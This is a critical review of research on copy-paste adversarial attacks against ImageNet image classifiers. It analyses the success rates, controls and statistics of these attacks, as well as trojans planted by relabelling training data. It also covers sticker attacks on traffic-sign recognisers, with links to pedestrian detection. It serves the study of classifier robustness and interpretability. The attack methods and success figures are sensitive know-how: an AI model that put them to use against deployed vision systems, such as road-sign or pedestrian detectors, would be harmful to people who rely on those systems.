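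Casper and colleagues left out two kinds of earlier attack. They excluded Mu and Andreas's attacks because those weren't on ImageNet networks. They also excluded the attempt to turn traffic lights into flies because its examples didn't produce the target class. Adding a bee did not make the 2021 network classify the images as flies, even though bees and flies are similar.

### Five thousand similar pairs

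Casper and colleagues ran a broader test because nine pairs that people had already found to be vulnerable can't show how common such weaknesses are. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as the source, with the five target classes that the network most often confused it with. They used ten photographs for each of the 5,000 pairs, which gave 50,000 natural patches.

A patch counted as successful if it worked on at least half of the source images. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded. The best patch for each pair succeeded in 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or 19.3% (the paper prints 19.5%). The generated patches that guided the search were generally highly successful on the same pairs.

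A search through a quarter of a million pictures found no photograph that worked at least half the time for four in five pairs, even though these were the most easily confused classes. That success rate is low given how heavily the conditions favour the attacker, but the 963 working pairs are still about a hundred times as many as people had found by hand.

The successes were also clustered. Only 19% of the pairs had at least one working patch, and those pairs averaged 3.6 working patches out of ten. If the 3,451 working patches had been scattered over the pairs at random, about half of the pairs would have had at least one. Success seems to depend a good deal on the pair of classes, and if a pair is vulnerable, several photographs usually work. Some clustering is expected, because the ten photographs for a pair often show the same kind of thing.

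The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the program selects its ten photographs using the same 50 validation pictures on which the rates are measured. Photographs that did well on those pictures by chance are therefore more likely to be selected. For example, a patch with a true success rate of 40% has about a one in ten chance of fooling the network on 25 or more of 50 pictures. Measuring the rates on new pictures of the source class would have avoided this.

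Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one photograph fooled the network on at least one image. This is a very weak requirement, because each pair had 500 combinations of photograph and source image. If each combination had only a 1% chance of success and the combinations were independent, a pair would meet the requirement more than 99% of the time. When the network already confuses two classes, some source images must also be so close to the decision boundary that covering 15% of the image with almost anything could change the classification.

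### Pictures of the target class did better

As a control, Casper and colleagues tested the most obvious alternative to the attack, patches cut from the centres of photographs of the target class. They screened these at the same ratio as the patches from the search, keeping one candidate in thirty. Of the control patches, 10.4% succeeded, compared with 6.9% of the patches from the search.

The method is therefore less effective as an attack than the control. To make a network label an envelope "carton", it works better to paste in part of a carton.

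The search is at a disadvantage, though, because it discards every photograph that has the target among the network's ten most likely classes. Those photographs are the most likely to succeed, and the control keeps them. It is therefore rather surprising that the remaining photographs, which were meant not to resemble the target, still succeeded two thirds as often as photographs of the target.

In the control, one in ten plain photographs of the target class worked at least half the time, whereas such photographs did almost nothing in the 2021 test. The 2021 test used random target classes and patches less than half as large, and nobody had selected the best ones. Much of the success in the large test must therefore come from similar classes, larger patches and selection, not from anything strange about the pasted objects.

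The paper lacks a control that would show how much the embeddings contribute. The team could have drawn 300 photographs at random for each pair, applied the same filter and kept the best ten. If those had succeeded 5% of the time, the ranking would be adding very little to trial and error. I would like to see this comparison because more screening helps, while more generated patches don't.

### Why a weaker attack can still be useful

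Casper and colleagues meant the program mainly as a way to find flaws in a network, not as a way to attack it. If pasting a cat onto an envelope makes the network classify it as a carton, an engineer has found an odd association that can be described in a sentence and perhaps repaired. The engineer learns nothing about the network if the pasted image is part of a carton.

A photograph is also easier to interpret than a generated patch, which may work through a faint pattern that people overlook, as Doan and colleagues' flower patches seem to. An ordinary photograph can contain such a pattern too, but when ten different photographs of cats all work, the cat is the most likely explanation. The failures that matter in practice also often involve natural objects in unusual combinations, which the search produces.

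In their 2023 work, Casper and colleagues tested this usefulness on people. They retrained a ResNet-50 to have twelve trojans, flaws that each make the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contains a particular trigger. For example, a strawberry pasted beside a red wolf made the network answer "goose". For each of nine methods, they then showed 100 people ten pictures produced by that method and asked them to pick out the trigger from eight options.

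SNAFUE was among the best of the nine methods, along with two based on generated patches and one that generates an image of what most strongly activates the target class. But no single method helped people identify the right trigger more than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The team also notes that planted flaws are likely to be easier to find than real ones, because this kind of retraining creates a very strong association.

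The team drew the target classes for the planted flaws at random, so most were unrelated to the source images, yet the pasted triggers still worked on at least 80% of those images. A network of this type can therefore learn to classify a wolf as a goose when a strawberry is pasted into the picture. If pasted objects rarely cause such errors in ordinary networks, it is probably because ordinary training seldom creates such a strong link between an object and a class, not because the network is unable to represent one.

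### Cats and cartons, birds and killer whales

Some of the findings in the large test are easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons and photocopiers as printers. Pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles, and pictures of black and white birds made it classify great white sharks as killer whales.

Casper and colleagues sort such findings into two types, and attribute the cats and the children to one of them, bias in the dataset. Cats like to sit in boxes, so the training pictures of cartons presumably contain more cats than those of envelopes do, and likewise for children with tricycles and tandems. A network that treats a cat as evidence for a carton has learned something true about its training pictures, but it misclassifies an envelope when a cat sits next to it.

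Killer whales don't usually appear with birds, but the network seems to use one internal feature for any large patch of black next to white, whether it belongs to a bird or a whale. The team groups this with two other findings, that parallel lines turn frying pans into spatulas and that red or orange cars turn rock crabs into fiddler crabs. The 2019 examples divide the same way, with the noodles relying on objects that often appear together and the baseball on a shared feature.

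The sorting is based on plausibility, and the team says only that the second type is "presumably" due to shared representations. Counting the cats in the training pictures of both classes would test the first explanation directly. The large test covered only one ResNet18, so trying the same photographs on other ImageNet networks would also help. A bias in the dataset should affect any network trained on it, as the blue water did for Mu and Andreas, while a shared feature might be specific to one network, as the igloo was.

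Other findings are ambiguous. Pasting in white fur changed the predicted class from electric locomotive to steam locomotive, perhaps because the fur looks like a cloud of steam. Pasting in patches of text changed it from mitten to wool, perhaps because pictures of wool contain real text on the paper labels around balls of yarn.

### Where the search goes wrong

The most important failure for judging these results is that the search sometimes finds photographs that look like the target class. In one case, the program pasted African elephants into pictures of hippopotamuses, and the network classified them as Indian elephants. The filter should have excluded these elephant photographs, since one would expect "Indian elephant" to be among the network's ten most likely classes for any elephant. Evidently it wasn't for these, so the filter lets through more lookalikes than its rule suggests.

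Casper and colleagues don't report how many of the 3,451 successful patches are of this kind, so someone would have to look through the patches to find out. If the number is large, the 6.9% overstates how often an object unlike the target can fool the network, and the search results and the control differ less than they seem to.

The search can also miss a weakness even when the right image is in the collection. The team tested this by planting four flaws in the ResNet18, each with a known trigger, and adding the triggers to the candidate images. Out of 265,457 images, the clownfish ranked 63rd, the strawberry 2,592nd, the green star 2,899th and the smiley face 36,106th, so only the clownfish made the top 300. Instead of the strawberry, the program found goldfish of a similar colour, which give a partial clue to the trigger. For the star and the face, it chose pictures that resembled the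 target class.

Three of the four triggers were thus in roughly the top 1%, which shows that the ranking is informative, but the cutoff was at about 0.1%. Screening 3,000 photographs instead of 300 would have reached the strawberry and the star, with ten times as much computation for that step. A search may therefore find nothing only because the right photograph ranked below the cutoff, for example in 2,592nd place. Screening more photographs also can't find one that isn't in the collection.

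Other successful attacks are hard to learn from. The photographs that made the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies had no visible theme. The photographs that made it mistake redbones for vizslas, both reddish-brown dog breeds, had several themes that might have been responsible: brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. One way to find out which mattered would be to cut up the photographs and paste the pieces separately.

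A person still has to look at the ten photographs and say what they have in common. Casper and colleagues also tried to automate this step, using one model to caption each photograph and GPT-3.5, an early version of ChatGPT, to summarise the captions. This worked well for the cats and the children, but the summary for the killer whales was "birds" and the one for the fiddler crabs was "vehicles, mainly cars". Both left out the colours that probably explain why the patches worked. Current models that process images directly would very likely do better, since the captions may already have left out the colours.

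## The test between unrelated classes: clothing to traffic objects

In the large test on similar classes, the attack was easier because the network already gave the target class some probability on the source images. An attack between unrelated classes doesn't have this advantage. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2022 that computed attacks often work between arbitrary classes, but that they knew of no earlier copy-paste attack that did.

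In 2023, Casper and colleagues reworded this to "no successful examples from any previous works of class-universal copy/paste attacks". This must mean that nobody had made a class-universal copy-paste attack between dissimilar classes, because the sentence appears in a passage about such classes, right after the remark that computed attacks often work between arbitrary ones. Without that restriction it would be false, since the same appendix repeats six class-universal copy-paste attacks from 2019 and 2021, including the ones on whales and bees. Adding "class-universal" also made the claim more accurate, because the pretzel classified as a hermit crab and the forest path classified as a viaduct were single pictures.

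### Ten kinds of clothing and ten things on the road

Casper and colleagues wanted a case with practical consequences, and chose the question of how a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian. They cite the official report on a 2018 collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. ImageNet has no class for pedestrians, so they used clothes, which often appear in pictures with people:

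- **Source classes:** academic gown, apron, bikini, cardigan, jean, jersey, maillot (a swimsuit), suit, sweatshirt and trench coat.
- **Target classes:** fire engine, garbage truck, racer (a racing car), sports car, streetcar, tow truck, trailer truck, trolleybus, street sign and traffic light.

Combining every source class with every target class gives 100 pairs. For each pair, the researchers ran SNAFUE, their automated search, on the same ResNet18 as before. The search kept ten photographs per pair, or 1,000 in total.

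Clothes and trucks are unrelated by most standards, and in WordNet they share little beyond being manufactured objects. But other pairs of classes are even less related. People in coats and suits often stand in streets, so some source images may have a car or a street sign in the background.

The experiment only loosely models the danger to pedestrians. In a car, the dangerous error is failing to detect the person, whatever the system detects instead. This test counts an attack as successful only if the network assigns the image to one chosen traffic class. If a pasted photograph made the network label a trench coat "umbrella", the attack would count as a failure, although a similar error in a car could be serious.

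### One photograph in a thousand

The generated patches that guided the search usually fooled the network on more than half of the source images. Of the 1,000 photographs, only one did. The results for similar classes show how large the drop is:

| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Photographs kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Photographs that fooled at least half of the source images | 6.9% | 0.1% |
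| Pairs with at least one such photograph | 19.3% | 1% |
| Pairs with a photograph that fooled at least one image | 99.98% | 87% |

Only one of the 100 clothing pairs had a photograph that worked at least half the time. If these pairs had been as vulnerable as the similar ones, about 19 would have had one. The 100 pairs share 20 classes, so they are not independent trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

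Generated patches of the same size worked on the same clothing images and the same network, so the images can't be unusually hard to attack and the patches can't be too small. Natural photographs must lack something that the generated patches have.

### Orange circles on a suit

The one success made the network classify suits as traffic lights. Casper and colleagues say the photographs for this pair show "orange circles".

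The ten photographs for the pair had an average success rate of 22.6%, the highest of any clothing pair, compared with 99.2% for the generated patches. Since one photograph reached at least 50%, the other nine averaged at most about 20%.

The suit-to-traffic-light attack's average success rate of 22.6% is low, but it is close to the rates for some well-known attacks between similar classes. When the same program repeated the bee-to-fly attack, its ten photographs averaged 25%, and those for pufferfish to lionfish averaged 23.6%. The 50% threshold is therefore strict, and many photographs from accepted copy-paste attacks would fail it too.

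The result is less impressive because the pasted photographs look a bit like the target. They show orange circles, and a traffic light consists largely of coloured circles, one of them often orange. The bee-to-fly attack pasted in a traffic light, which looks nothing like a fly. The photographs of orange circles did pass the search's filter against lookalikes, but that filter also let through African elephants when the target was "Indian elephant". The filter also tested the photographs in a different form from the small patches on the suit, where an orange disc may look more like a lamp.

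This is a cross-class attack, since the source and target classes are clearly unrelated. It worked on at least half of the images of a whole class, which makes it better evidence than any single picture. But it doesn't show that an object unlike the target can do the same, so, like the team's attempt to turn traffic lights into flies, it falls short of a clear success.

### What "at least one image" means

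The 2023 account also reports that 54% of the 1,000 photographs fooled the network on at least one source image, and that 87 of the 100 pairs had at least one such photograph. Casper and colleagues conclude that copy-paste attacks between dissimilar classes are "possible but more challenging".

As with the similar classes, however, fooling the network at least once in 50 attempts is a weak requirement. If a photograph has the same, independent chance $p$ of success on every image, then $1 - (1 - p)^{50} = 0.54$ gives $p \approx 1.5\%$. A photograph that fails on 98 or 99 images out of 100 would therefore be enough to produce the reported figure.

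The real average could be higher or lower, because results vary between photographs and between images. It can't be below about 1.1% on the images tested, since 54% of the photographs each fooled at least one image in 50. It also can't be above 22.6%, the average for the best pair.

The same assumption doesn't fit the results for the pairs. If every photograph had a 54% chance of fooling the classifier on at least one image, the chance that all ten photographs for a pair would fail is $0.46^{10}$, or about 0.04%. Nearly all of the 100 pairs should then have had a success, but 13 had none, so the successes must be concentrated in some of the pairs.

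The share of photographs that fooled the classifier on at least one image probably varied a great deal between pairs. If these shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, on average half of the photographs would succeed at least once, and about 91 of the 100 pairs would have at least one success. The reported figures, 54% and 87, suggest slightly more variation.

One possible reason is that the network associates some kinds of clothing with some traffic objects. Another is that the test pastes all ten photographs for a pair onto the same 50 images. If one picture of a trench coat has a streetcar in the background, covering part of the coat may be enough to make "streetcar" the top answer, whatever the pasted photograph shows. Most of the ten photographs could then succeed on that one image, while a pair without such an image might have no successes. Reporting how many different source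 images produced the successes would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing and scoring on the same images

As in the test on similar classes, the program chose the ten photographs for each pair using the same 50 images on which it then scored them. This inflates the scores, which matters more when counting the photographs that succeeded at least once.

Across the 100 pairs, the program screened 30,000 candidate photographs. At the extreme, only the 540 that it kept and counted as successes would have fooled any image. That is 1.8% of the candidates, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.04% per image, or one in 2,750. The true rate is probably higher, because the program ranks photographs by average probability and may have discarded some that fooled an image. It may also have drawn new random positions for the final scoring. Still, the 54% success rate among photographs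 chosen this way is weak evidence of how an ordinary photograph would perform.

The selection makes the negative result stronger for the stricter count. Only one photograph in 1,000 reached 50%, even though the program chose the best ten of 300 on the same images used for the test. Even that one might have scored lower on new images of suits.

Two missing controls matter more. For the clothing pairs, the team reports no result for pieces cut from photographs of the target, the control that succeeded 10.4% of the time between similar classes. If pieces of fire engines also almost never made the network classify an apron as a fire engine, probably no photograph of this size would work. If the pieces often worked, the failure of photographs of other objects would have more to do with what they show. The team also reports no control with a patch of noise, which would show how many of the 54%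 succeeded just by hiding the clothes.

The experiment used one small network and one combination of categories, and eight of the ten targets were vehicles. Its results may not hold for attacks on animals or food, or on another network.

### A weak search or a limit of photographs

Casper and colleagues leave two explanations open. Either SNAFUE is bad at finding photographs that work between unrelated classes, or copy-paste attacks in general rarely work between such classes.

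The search ranked three of the four planted triggers too low to be tried, which is good reason to distrust it. Its ranking also ignores how strongly a photograph activates the right features, and strong activation is probably what an attack between unrelated classes needs most.

A simple calculation shows why. ResNet18 averages its final features over all positions before computing the class scores, so the covered part and the rest of the picture contribute roughly in proportion to their areas. If the patch covers a share $a$ of the picture, the target $T$ scores higher than the source class $S$ when

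$$a\,(p_T - p_S) > (1 - a)\,(s_S - s_T)$$

Here $p$ is the score a class would get from the patch alone, and $s$ is its score from the rest of the picture. These patches cover about 15% of the picture, so the target's lead over the source in $p$ has to be about 5.7 times the source's lead over the target in $s$.

In the earlier invented example of the whale, the scene gave "grey whale" 12 points, "great white shark" 11 and "school bus" 1. To change the classifier's answer to "great white shark", a patch of this size would have to score more than 5.7 points higher for that class than for "grey whale". To change it to "school bus", the difference would have to be more than 62 points. A generated patch can come closer to such a value than an ordinary photograph can, because the optimisation keeps strengthening whichever features help, while a photograph has only the features of what it shows.

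The calculation is simplified, but its result is consistent with other cases where plain photographs failed, such as the random pictures of the target class in 2021 and the real flowers.

The filter makes success harder. Every photograph that passes it supports at least ten other classes more strongly than the target. By the same reasoning, the classifier can then choose the target only if the rest of the picture supports it more than each of those ten. This is quite likely for a similar target, since a picture of a whale already supports "great white shark", but there is usually no reason to expect it for an unrelated one. The rule that excludes lookalikes therefore also excludes most of the photographs that could work, so the low success rate is partly due to a strict definition of success.

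A limit of natural photographs seems to explain most of the result better than a weak search does. The same search with the same settings found working photographs for 963 similar pairs, so it isn't weak in general. But the experiment doesn't rule out that some photograph in the collection would have worked.

A complete search could settle this for one network and one collection. Each run of the network gives probabilities for all 1,000 classes, so pasting a photograph into a picture of a suit tests every target at once. Trying all 265,457 photographs on the 50 images of each of the ten clothing classes would take about 133 million runs, which is feasible for a network as small as ResNet18. The search would cover 999 targets per source class instead of ten. The experimenters could then test the best photographs on new images and see what those photographs depict.

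### Links planted on purpose

The strawberry that made a retrained network label red wolves as geese already showed that a network can link an ordinary object to an unrelated class. In the same 2023 study, Casper and colleagues also planted four links without pasting anything in. For example, they used a detector to find training pictures that happened to contain a fork, and changed the labels of those pictures to "cicada". They set the detector so that this affected about one training picture in 1,500. They did the same for three other objects. The table gives the success rates on validation images, together with those for two objects that the team pasted in:

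| Object | How it gets into the picture | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | already in the scene | any | cicada | 30.8% |
| sandwich | already in the scene | any | cellphone | 37.2% |
| apple | already in the scene | any | bucket | 38.7% |
| donut | already in the scene | any | spoonbill | 42.8% |
| strawberry | pasted | red wolf | goose | 92.0% |
| clownfish | pasted | any | albatross | 93.3% |

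The network learned all the planted links while its overall accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The strawberry comes closest to a class-universal copy-paste attack. Each time the team added a strawberry to a picture of a red wolf and changed the label to "goose", they also added one to a picture from another class and kept that picture's label. The network therefore had to learn to associate "goose" with the combination of wolf and strawberry.

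The pasted pictures probably worked better because the picture was nearly the same every time, with only small changes in colour and noise. Real forks differ in size, angle and lighting, and the detector may have missed some or found forks that weren't there. The first four rows are more relevant to ordinary objects, but in those tests the object was part of the original scene, so they don't show whether a pasted fork would work as well.

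The planted pictures would also have made up a large share of their class. One picture in 1,500 is about 850 pictures in a training set of 1.28 million, and an average ImageNet class has about 1,280. After the change, roughly 40% of the pictures labelled "cicada" would have contained a fork, and even then a fork produced the answer "cicada" less than a third of the time.

Casper and colleagues compare the planted fork to the association between forks and food that any network trained on ImageNet learns. Networks learn such associations from things that appear together, such as noodles and woks. An ordinary object would have to appear in a large share of an unrelated class's training pictures to be linked to it just as strongly, and people would then probably have noticed the connection.

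### Later tests, including traffic signs

In *Copy-paste attacks*, Bi and Qu tried the idea on a small model car with a camera. They used 16 traffic signs from four classes: forward, left, right and stop. They copied pieces of some signs, such as an arrow or the letters "ST" from a stop sign, printed them as stickers and put them on the others. They tested each network about 1,600 times, with ten sticker designs on 16 signs from varying distances and angles.

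For comparison, they also tried graffiti-like stickers based on the 2017 method of Eykholt and colleagues. The table shows how often each network still recognised the sign:

| Network | Plain signs | Copied pieces | Graffiti stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet26-CBAM | 94% | 60% | 86% |
| ResNet18 | 91% | 43% | 81% |
| ResNet34 | 86% | 39% | 78% |
| AlexNet | 70% | 27% | 66% |

The copied pieces clearly did more damage than the graffiti. Retraining the networks barely helped, even with such stickers on about a quarter of the training pictures. ResNet18 reached only 44% accuracy on signs with copied pieces.

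Bi and Qu describe the attack as targeted, and in one example the classifier labeled a right-turn sign with "ST" on it as "stop" with a probability of 67%. But they don't report a targeted success rate. They also counted an attack as successful when no class had a probability above 50%, so an attack could succeed just by making the classifier uncertain.

By a rough calculation from their figures for each class, ResNet18 got about 900 of the 1,600 answers wrong with copied pieces, and about 170 of those wrong answers were "forward". None of the ten sticker designs contained a piece of a "forward" sign, so at least about a fifth of the errors went to a class that the sticker didn't show. The network may have answered "forward" when it couldn't recognise a sign, because the training set also used that label for 200 pictures of road without any sign.

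Even a complete targeted result would be weak evidence about whether the attack works between unrelated classes, because all four classes are road signs and the pasted piece often comes from the target. When the network classifies a sign with half the word "STOP" on it as a stop sign, it is responding to text that is actually in the image.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the clothing test on another network or with a more thorough search. A complete search with natural photographs on the ten clothing classes would be about as large as a test already run on computed patches. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted the ten ImageNet-Patch patches in three sizes at a dense grid of positions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing more than 100 million results.
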